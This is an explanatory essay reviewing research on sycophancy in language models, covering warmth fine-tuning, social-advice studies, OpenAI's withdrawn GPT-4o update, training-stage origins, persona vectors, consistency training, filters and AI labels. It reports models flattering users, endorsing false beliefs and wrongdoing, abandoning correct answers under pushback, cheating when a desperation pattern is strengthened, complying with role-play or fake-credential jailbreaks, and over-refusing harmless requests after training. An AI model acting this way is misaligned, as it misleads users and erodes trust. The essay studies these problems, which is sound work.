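Suppose you have a 50% chance of being right, and an adviser tells you that you are right. If the adviser says this to 90% of people who are right and 20% of people who are wrong, your chance of being right rises to 82%. If the adviser instead says it to 70% of people who are wrong, your chance rises only to 56%.

### Five models trained to be warmer

In human writing, warm language may often go together with a reluctance to contradict. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher therefore expected that training a model to sound warmer would also make it less accurate (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, April 2026).

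The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote every reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers instructed it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same, and checked 50 of the new replies against the originals.

The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) five finished models on the warm replies: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the new versions sounded warmer.

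The original models answered 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the average on plain questions was about 7.

The warm models mostly kept their general abilities. They did about as well as before on school mathematics and a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were somewhat shorter, but this explained less than half a point of the extra errors.

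Ibrahim and colleagues also added a personal remark to each question, such as a sentence saying that the user felt sad. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals:

| What the user's remark expressed | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No remark | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
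| Sadness | 11.9 |

In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and replies, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" The warm models made errors most often when users were sad, which is also when a person would be most tempted to avoid correcting a friend. But sad users still need correct answers, for example to medical questions.

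When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as increased sycophancy, but only about four of those points seem to come from agreeing with the user, because the gap was already 6.8 points when users stated no belief.

### Did the warmth cause the mistakes?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the examples are about, so Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Cold models made fewer errors than warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models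 to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tried cold training on only two models.

The cold control shows that training on these conversations, or changing the style of the replies, is not enough on its own to cause the errors, but it doesn't isolate warmth perfectly. Cold replies were also more concise and direct, which may suit factual questions, and any resulting gain in accuracy could hide damage from the training itself. For GPT-4o, the researchers also had to use a gentler training setting for the cold version than for the warm one.

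A neutral control would help. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran one with three models and 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. They trained one version of each model on ChatGPT's original replies and another on warm rewrites. The table gives the average change in accuracy on the tests of trivia, misconceptions and medicine, calculated from their results:

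| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |
| Average | −6.3 points | −5.9 points |

Training without any added warmth did just as much harm. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

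This objection is serious but may not apply fully to the *Nature* study. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations as that study, and two of their models were small, with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Their neutral replies also may not have been a fair comparison. An early version of ChatGPT wrote them, so a model trained to imitate them could have learned its mistakes as well as its manner. A fairer control would have GPT-4o rewrite the same replies in a neutral tone.

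The best evidence that warmth itself can do harm comes from experiments without fine-tuning, because unsuitable training data can't explain their results. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warm, accuracy often fell too, though less consistently than with fine-tuning. With users who stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 3.1 70B. Shi and colleagues found that a warm prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%.

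The effect isn't universal, though. The same warm prompt halved Llama 3.1 8B's score in medical reasoning but raised its score in mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed instructions led it to write out more of its reasoning.

### Advice from a chatbot that takes your side

People ask chatbots trivia questions, which have right answers, but also personal ones, such as whether they treated a friend badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) compared the responses of 11 models with people's judgements of the same situations.

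One set of 2,000 posts came from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers were voted in the wrong. In an example quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the user, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable."

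On average, the models sided with the writers of these posts 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of the actions described in a set of statements about deception, lawbreaking and other harmful behaviour. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher.

That last figure seems to mean 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The study's headline result, that models endorse users "49% more often than humans", also appears to be in percentage points, as the average of three gaps (48, 51 and 47). A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero.

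The human rate was zero only because the researchers had left out every writer whom readers supported. Judging these posts by coin toss would also clear about half the writers, so the 51% doesn't by itself show that models favour whoever is asking. The gap on ordinary advice is better evidence of that. But the 51% does show that a model's endorsement is weak evidence that the writer was right. Even if the models endorsed everyone who was in the right, their endorsement would raise a writer's chance of being right from 50% to only 66%, since 100 / (100 + 51) ≈ 0.66.

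### Surer, less sorry and more satisfied

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts in which readers had judged the person to be wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, participants chatted with a model about a real conflict from their own lives, and the researchers had instructed the model either to take the participant's side or not to.

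The table shows the difference that the agreeable replies made on seven-point scales:

| | Imagined conflict, 804 people | Imagined conflict, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

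For people's own conflicts, the reported margins of error imply a Cohen's d of roughly 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.3 for willingness to repair the relationship. Effects were larger for imagined conflicts, probably because people know less about them and have no settled opinion to defend.

Participants' behaviour changed as well as their ratings. Of the people who had received criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

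People rated their trust in the agreeable model 6% to 9% higher on questionnaires, and some described it as "objective" or "fair". Agreement therefore seems to raise stated trust more reliably than a humanlike manner, which made no significant difference in the ten-country study. Something similar may happen outside experiments. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In the rare conversations where the chatbot undermined users' judgement, those users at first rated the conversations positively.

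The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no comparison group that got a neutral reply or no reply. They therefore can't show whether the agreeable chatbot made people more stubborn or the critical one made them more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right, and their greater confidence wouldn't have been a mistake.

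### Does an agreeable chatbot push people to extremes?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included the missing comparison with people who got no advice. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and what the stock market would do. After saying which way they were leaning, they either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, or talked to a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

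About 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the view the user already leaned towards. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that such advice would drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

Without advice, the final decisions of people with opposite leanings were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the arguments supported the user, and the gap narrowed by only 0.03, which could be due to chance.

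Extra agreement made the advice less useful, but a moderately one-sided adviser can still be better than none. The remaining 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the other side. Talking to this chatbot also slightly improved people's accuracy on questions with a right answer, by 0.12 standard deviations.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users have learned to discount a chatbot's usual level of agreement, so that only an unusual amount misleads them. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less often. This is only a correlation, and frequent users may differ in other ways.

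These results don't show that advice about personal conflicts is harmless. A chatbot can give users new facts about investments, but when a user asks about a quarrel, it has only that user's account, and the user's self-image is at stake.

The two studies' results on what users like also seem to conflict, but the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism, and participants preferred the agreeable model. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a lot of agreement with even more, and participants found the more sycophantic model slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Both results would make sense if people like a chatbot to be on their side without overdoing it.

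### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that was too sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what happened.

ChatGPT's training rewards it for several things, including correct answers, safety and users' approval. For an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward based on how often users clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

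Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The standard test results also looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The update reached all users on 25 April. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One complaint on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, said the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

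OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce GPT‑4o's sycophancy quickly, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

A compliment may be pleasant once and tiresome by the tenth time, and a comparison of single answers would miss that. This could explain why the test users liked a model that drew so many complaints. Alternatively, most users may have liked the update while a minority complained loudly. OpenAI's two accounts don't settle this, because they include no figures for how many people complained or how much more sycophantic the model had become. The company also describes its explanation of the cause as an early assessment.

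### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in their experiment, and there was no significant trend after 2024.

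But people may get different answers from a chatbot than researchers do. Most studies send their questions through an API, a connection that lets a program query a model directly, without the chatbot's usual website. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, put the same Reddit conflicts to four models both ways. They looked for four behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's description of the problem, and siding with whichever person was asking. The table shows how often these occurred overall:

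| Model | On the chatbot's website | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic on the website. Companies may instruct the website versions to be friendlier, but Klem and Peters couldn't identify the cause.

These percentages don't measure how often the advice was bad. Softening a criticism is often tactful, and a friend might validate someone's feelings before disagreeing with them. The test for siding with the user is more informative. Klem and Peters described each of 1,000 conflicts from both people's points of view, in separate conversations, and counted how often the model told both that they weren't in the wrong. Random answers would produce this result 25% of the time. DeepSeek did this for 43% of the conflicts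 when used on its website and 82% when used through the API.

Even with this measure, a model that blamed neither side would look sycophantic, because it could only say that the person was or wasn't at fault. You can still try the same check on a chatbot that supports you, by starting a new conversation and describing the quarrel as the other person would. If it supports them too, its first answer was very little evidence that you were right.

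Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports much lower rates from real conversations. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people wanted personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Sycophancy here included behaviors like excessive praise and giving in when challenged, so these figures can't be compared directly with Klem and Peters's.

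Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back against Claude's answer (18% compared with 9%). Anthropic gives this as one reason for the high rate in conversations about relationships, where 21% of users pushed back, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. But at those rates, the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point:

(21% − 15%) × (18% − 9%) ≈ 0.5 points

Most of the difference must have another cause. Anthropic also mentions that Claude hears only one side of the story, which seems a better explanation.

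Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test on relationships. Each model had to continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had already been sycophantic. This makes the test hard, because models tend to stay consistent with what is already in a conversation. But choosing conversations where older models failed may make a newer one look better. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from new training data aimed at the problem.

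### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

Warmth can be useful. Someone grieving may not want a list of facts from a chatbot, and a cold reply could discourage them from asking for help. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, training on warm replies raised Llama's score on a counselling test from 3.47 to 4.28 and DeepSeek's from 3.55 to 4.49. But GPT-4o graded the replies, so the scores don't measure whether anyone felt better.

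For users, warmth and agreement seem to have separate effects. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, half of the replies had a warm, humanlike tone and half had a neutral, machine-like one. Tone didn't significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to reconcile. Agreement affected both, whether the tone was warm or neutral, so making chatbots sound colder wouldn't solve the problem if they kept telling users they were right.

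Separating warmth from inaccuracy is harder in the models themselves. Shi and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for warmth in response to emotional messages and directness in response to factual ones. Of the eight prompts they tested, this one gave GPT-4o mini its best trivia score. But trivia questions aren't emotional, so the prompt may have helped simply by making the model less warm.

They also trained models on 4,803 examples closer to the tests, with a tone to suit each task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm where a user might be seeking agreement and warm for emotional support. Other versions learned from warm replies to everything. One test measured whether models stick to what they otherwise state as true when a prompt puts pressure on them:

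| Model | Warm replies to everything | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 62% |

Despite the paper's title, this suggests that constant warmth does have a drawback. On common misconceptions, though, the models trained to be warm throughout did as well or slightly better. Matching the tone to the task also didn't eliminate sycophancy. On a separate test, the share of answers in which Llama went along with the user fell from 96.3% to 90.4%.

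Choosing a tone for each task also doesn't address the hardest case, when someone is upset and wrong about a fact in the same message. A good doctor can comfort a frightened patient and still correct a dangerous belief about their medicine. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Flattery is unlikely to be a good substitute. Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether it made users more receptive to opposing arguments and found no evidence that it did.

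## Why models react to social cues, and training them not to

Flattery can make a model more likely to comply with a request, and an objection can make it drop a correct answer. The three main explanations are that the model may be continuing patterns in human text, that post-training may have rewarded agreeable replies, and that the cue may be real evidence about who is asking and why.

### What each explanation predicts

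Human writing contains many examples of people deferring to experts and returning favours. A model trained to predict that writing may give a helpful reply to an expert's request more often than to a stranger's. If so, models should react to social cues as soon as pretraining ends, before anyone trains them to be helpful.

If post-training causes the reaction, it should be weak before post-training and grow during it. An opinion should also count for more when it comes from the user than when it comes from someone else, because the user is the person the answer has to please.

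If models treat cues as evidence, their reaction should depend on how informative the cue is. A cue that reveals nothing about the asker or the question should have no effect.

More than one explanation can be true. Meincke and colleagues credit both human text and human feedback for the effect of persuasion on models.

### When a credential should change the answer

Suppose that 90% of the people who ask a certain question are benign and 10% are malicious. If 20% of the benign askers and 40% of the malicious ones say they are doctors, Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who says so is benign:

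(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 82%

The claim lowers the chance from 90% to 82%, because malicious askers are twice as likely to make it. If the 20% and 40% were swapped, the claim would raise the chance to 95%. If both groups made the claim equally often, the chance would stay at 90%.

Whether to help also depends on the stakes. Suppose that misuse would do six times as much harm as proper use does good. Helping is then worthwhile only if there are more than six benign askers for every malicious one. There are 12 among people who don't claim to be doctors but only 4.5 among people who do, so a model should help the first group and refuse the second. Becoming more helpful after the claim would therefore be an error. Helping people who make the claim would be reasonable if benign askers made it often enough, compared with malicious ones, to bring the ratio in that group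 above six.

Nobody knows these percentages exactly, and they can change. If a claim is easy to fake and gets results, more malicious askers will make it, so it is unlikely to remain good evidence. For example, if 80% of malicious askers said they were doctors, the chance that someone who claimed to be a doctor was benign would fall to 69%.

Some of the persuasion results are hard to explain as a sensible use of evidence. In Meincke and colleagues' authority example, the person asking was Marie Curie, who died in 1934. In their reciprocity example, the user had copied instructions by hand instead of photographing them. Neither detail is evidence of whether the real user is benign, but both kinds of prompt raised compliance.

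A user's opinion about a fact can be evidence too. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a negotiation would end a certain way. Some prompts gave no opinion, some said that a named person expected the outcome, and some said that the user did.

The user's opinion moved all six models further than the other person's. If a model's estimate was 50% when the opinion came from the other person, it would typically be about 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 65% for Llama 3.2 3B when the same opinion came from the user. Part of this difference might be reasonable, since users often know more about their own situation than a stranger. For GPT-4o mini, about four-fifths of the total shift occurred even when the opinion came from the other person, so most of its reaction can't be an attempt to please the user.

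### Do raters reward agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, is a major source of the idea that human feedback causes sycophancy. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had collected for training, then tested which qualities predicted the answer raters preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single quality changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

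They also found that, for the most convincing misconceptions, the model that scored answers during Claude 2's training preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user over a helpful correction 45% of the time. However, Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage of training, so the scoring can't have been the only cause.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues checked the same Anthropic data and two other collections in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The corresponding gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries.

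The researchers argue that raters often preferred agreement because the user was right. This is only partly convincing, because in Chatbot Arena the gap in favor of agreeable answers was 14 points for correct factual claims but 23 points for mistaken claims about morals or relationships. When users made mistaken claims of that kind in Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. Whether human feedback rewards flattery seems to depend on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge.

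Developers can also have a language model grade the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with instructions that favoured either the value or its opposite. On average, the model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time when the instructions favoured the value and 36.9% when they favoured the opposite.

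The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 random values, the direction varied. So well-meant grading instructions can make a model more sycophantic, though the effect here was small.

### Before and after post-training

A more direct test is to measure the same model after each stage of its training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did this with three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. This table shows how sycophantic their advice was, averaged over measures such as validating the user and accepting the user's view of the problem:

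| Model | After pretraining | After learning from example answers | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Nearly all of the increase in sycophancy came when the models learned to imitate example answers. Across three tests, preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

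This doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Stronger models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had already been through preference tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an agreeable manner could have passed from one model to the next through the examples.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a suggested answer. Simply counting changed answers can mislead, because a model with a strong initial preference changes its answer less often even if the suggestion has a large effect. They therefore measured:

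lead = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

Suppose a model gives answer C a probability of 60% and answer B 20%. C leads B by about 1.1 in log-odds, so a suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 1.5 towards B changes the model's answer. Another model gives C 95% and B 1%, a lead of about 4.6. A suggestion that shifts its log-odds by 3 towards B, twice as far, leaves its answer at C.

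When the suggestion came before the question, models reacted to it even without post-training, and a professor's suggestion swayed them more than an unreliable stranger's. In 196 of 200 such comparisons, ten for each combination of model and dataset, the difference went in the same direction before and after post-training. This supports the explanation that models learn these reactions from human text.

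The ranking only partly followed reliability, though. A user who insisted on an answer generally influenced the models more than a professor who specialized in the subject. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" contains no evidence for B, yet on the main test it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

Objections made after the model had answered had a different effect. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models without post-training usually kept their answer. Post-trained models dropped over half of the correct answers they had been least confident in, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been most confident in. When the user suggested a different answer, OLMo-2 switched every time, even on the questions where it had been most confident. A model that treated the objection as evidence would have switched less often on those questions.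 Qwen2.5 came closer to this, switching on only about a quarter of them.

Yang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. When users in their test pushed back, models gave up correct answers 59% to 78% of the time before post-training, and less often after learning from examples. But the users offered arguments and citations as well as plain objections. The models also produced many malformed replies before post-training, which are hard to grade. Perhaps models learn during pretraining to yield to arguments, and during post-training to yield to mere displeasure, but the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

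Pretraining data sometimes includes more than ordinary human text. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 model versions from 30 lines of development. They gave each model a moral question with a verdict already filled in, then had the user disagree. Most models gave way to some extent before post-training. But in OLMo-3 7B, the effect of the user's disagreement on the chance of switching verdicts rose from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after the developers added instructions and answers to the late pretraining data.

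Huang and Cai also found that pretraining predicted little about which questions a finished model would yield on. Knowing which questions Tülu-3 8B yielded on after preference tuning removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting which ones the finished version would yield on. Using the results of a different model built on the same pretrained model removed only 19%. Two models can therefore be equally sycophantic on average but yield on different questions, so a developer can't rely on tests of a related model.

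### Is the model playing a character?

Marks and colleagues combine the human-text and post-training explanations in their persona selection model. They propose that a language model learns many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. If developers ask for a cheerful, helpful character, the language model may add other traits that usually go with cheerfulness and helpfulness in human writing.

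The essay *LLMs roleplay characters* argues that most AI companies gave little thought to what sort of person their models would play, and that the result "talks in customer service voice all the time". Customer service workers also learn not to contradict customers, so a model that picks up their cheerfulness could pick up sycophancy too.

Research on models' internal activity gives this view some support. A persona vector is a pattern of activity associated with a trait. Researchers calculate it by prompting the model to show the trait and then its opposite:

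persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity with its opposite

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes certain patterns in a model's activity, called persona vectors, as controlling its character traits. Adding a trait's vector to the model's activity strengthens that trait, and subtracting it can suppress the trait without retraining, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

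Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found a vector for sycophancy in OLMo-3 7B after just 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early pretraining still worked on the finished model, so post-training seems to have built on an existing pattern. The sycophancy vector had less effect after preference tuning, which doesn't fit the idea that preference tuning is the main cause of sycophancy.

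But the same study found a vector for "evil", and the finished model isn't normally evil. Finding a vector shows that a model can represent a trait and that researchers can use the vector to change the model's behaviour, but not how much the trait affects ordinary conversations.

Models also have internal patterns for emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found them in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to theaipsychologist's *The Anthropic Problem*, there were 171 patterns, and strengthening the one for desperation made the model cheat more, while weakening it made the model cheat less. The pattern therefore influences behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything. If a user's deadline activated it, that might help explain why urgency affects models. Researchers could test this by blocking the pattern and checking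 whether the deadline still had an effect.

theaipsychologist considers the research important but objects that Anthropic looked for human emotions in something that isn't human. A search that begins with human emotion words could miss patterns that have no human equivalent.

The character view also risks being able to explain any result. It could explain why a model gives in to pressure by saying its character is eager to please, or why it resists by saying its character is principled. To be useful, the view has to predict which will happen. Huang and Cai's results suggest that knowing the pretrained model isn't enough to make that prediction. Anthropic's researchers themselves leave open how completely the view explains a model's behaviour.

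### Consistency training

Developers don't need to settle where a reaction comes from before trying to remove it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind study, trained models to give the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue:

1. Ask the model a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with two options, and save its answer.
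2. Add a cue to the question, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong.
3. Train the model to give its saved answer to the version with the cue.

For refusals, the plain version was a harmful request that the model refused. The other version disguised the request, for example as role-play, and the model had complied with it. The training objective is to minimize:

loss = −ln(probability of the saved answer, given the question with the cue)

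If the cue lowers the probability of the saved answer to 10%, the loss is 2.3. Raising the probability to 90% cuts the loss to 0.1. The model supplies its own answers, so developers don't have to write new ones or reuse answers from an older, weaker model.

The researchers also tried a second method, which trains the model's internal activity, rather than its answer, to be the same with and without the cue. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

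| | Before | Matching answers | Matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Answered plain knowledge questions correctly | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Fulfilled disguised harmful requests | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Answered harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Matching answers nearly eliminated compliance with this set of disguised requests, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. There were only 105 harmless requests, and they were chosen because they looked suspicious, so the refusal rate in ordinary use would be much lower. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help, but they didn't test this.

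Sycophancy fell less in Gemini, which had little to begin with. In four smaller models, matching answers raised by 10 to 13 percentage points the share of wrong suggestions they avoided, without making them noticeably worse at plain questions.

If the model's saved answer to the plain prompt is wrong, this training makes the model give that wrong answer more consistently. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that consistency training can worsen misbehaviour a model already has. Irpan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using only those harmful requests that the model refused when they were undisguised.

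Consistency training may also teach a model to ignore too much. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model learns to treat a cue as equally common among all askers, which is right for "I like answer A" but wrong for "I'm allergic to penicillin" or "I'm eleven years old". People have to decide which remarks are irrelevant, and the model may generalize from their examples in ways they didn't intend. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say their tests weren't exhaustive.

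The sycophancy training used only wrong suggestions, so a model could do well by learning to avoid whatever the user suggests, which would be a new mistake rather than independence. A better test would include correct suggestions and personal details that ought to change the answer.

Atwell and colleagues trained models to update their estimates according to Bayes' rule rather than to ignore opinions. In Llama 3.2 1B, one version of this training removed about 90% of the extra weight the model gave to the user's opinion. But the model began to give much more weight to other people's opinions, so the total effect of hearing that the user held an opinion fell by only a third.

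### Filters outside the model

Developers can also use a separate filter, a program that checks requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. If a user gets the model to write dangerous instructions by flattering it, claiming to be a doctor or inventing a deadline, the filter can still block the answer. A filter that checks only the answer doesn't receive those cues, so they can't influence it directly. A filter that checks the whole conversation has more context, but if it is a language model too, the same pressure might work on it.

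Two imperfect defences can be much better than one. If pressure gets a model to fulfil 30% of harmful requests and a filter misses 5% of harmful answers, only 1.5% of the requests succeed, provided the two defences fail independently. The real figure could be higher, because an unusual wording might get past both.

The main drawback is that filters also block harmless requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of the blocked requests are harmless. Even if it blocked only 0.1% of harmless requests, about half of the blocked requests would be harmless. A less strict filter blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through.

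A toxicologist and a poisoner might ask the same question and need the same answer, and a filter that sees only the text can't distinguish them. A company could check credentials outside the conversation instead. In the earlier example, if 20% of benign askers but only 1% of malicious ones could pass such a check, passing it would raise the chance that an asker was benign from 90% to 99.4%.

Filters are less suited to catching sycophancy than to catching instructions for making a poison. Those instructions are dangerous however the user asked for them, but whether "You were right to leave" is flattery or good advice depends on the conversation.

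## Labels, reminders and laws that tell people they are talking to a machine

Labels, reminders and warnings are meant to change how people react to a model, while training and filters change what it produces. A label tells people they are dealing with a machine, in the hope that they will drop the social habits that don't fit. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) likewise argue that knowing when AI is involved helps people make informed decisions.

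If CASA is right that social responses to computers are automatic, labels should not change them much. In most of the experiments below, labeling a text or chatbot as AI had little or no effect on how far it persuaded people, even when the label changed who they thought had written the words. Telling people what a chatbot was trying to do had a larger effect.

### Labels on persuasive messages

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before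 and after reading.

The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to 2.0, so the label probably removed less than a fifth of the effect. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, but chance could explain that difference. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

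People believed the labels. In the group with the AI label, 95% thought an AI had written the message, compared with 31% of the group without a label. But the label did not change people's views on the policy.

One weakness is that the label described the AI as an expert, which may have added as much credibility as the word "AI" took away. Earlier studies had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one.

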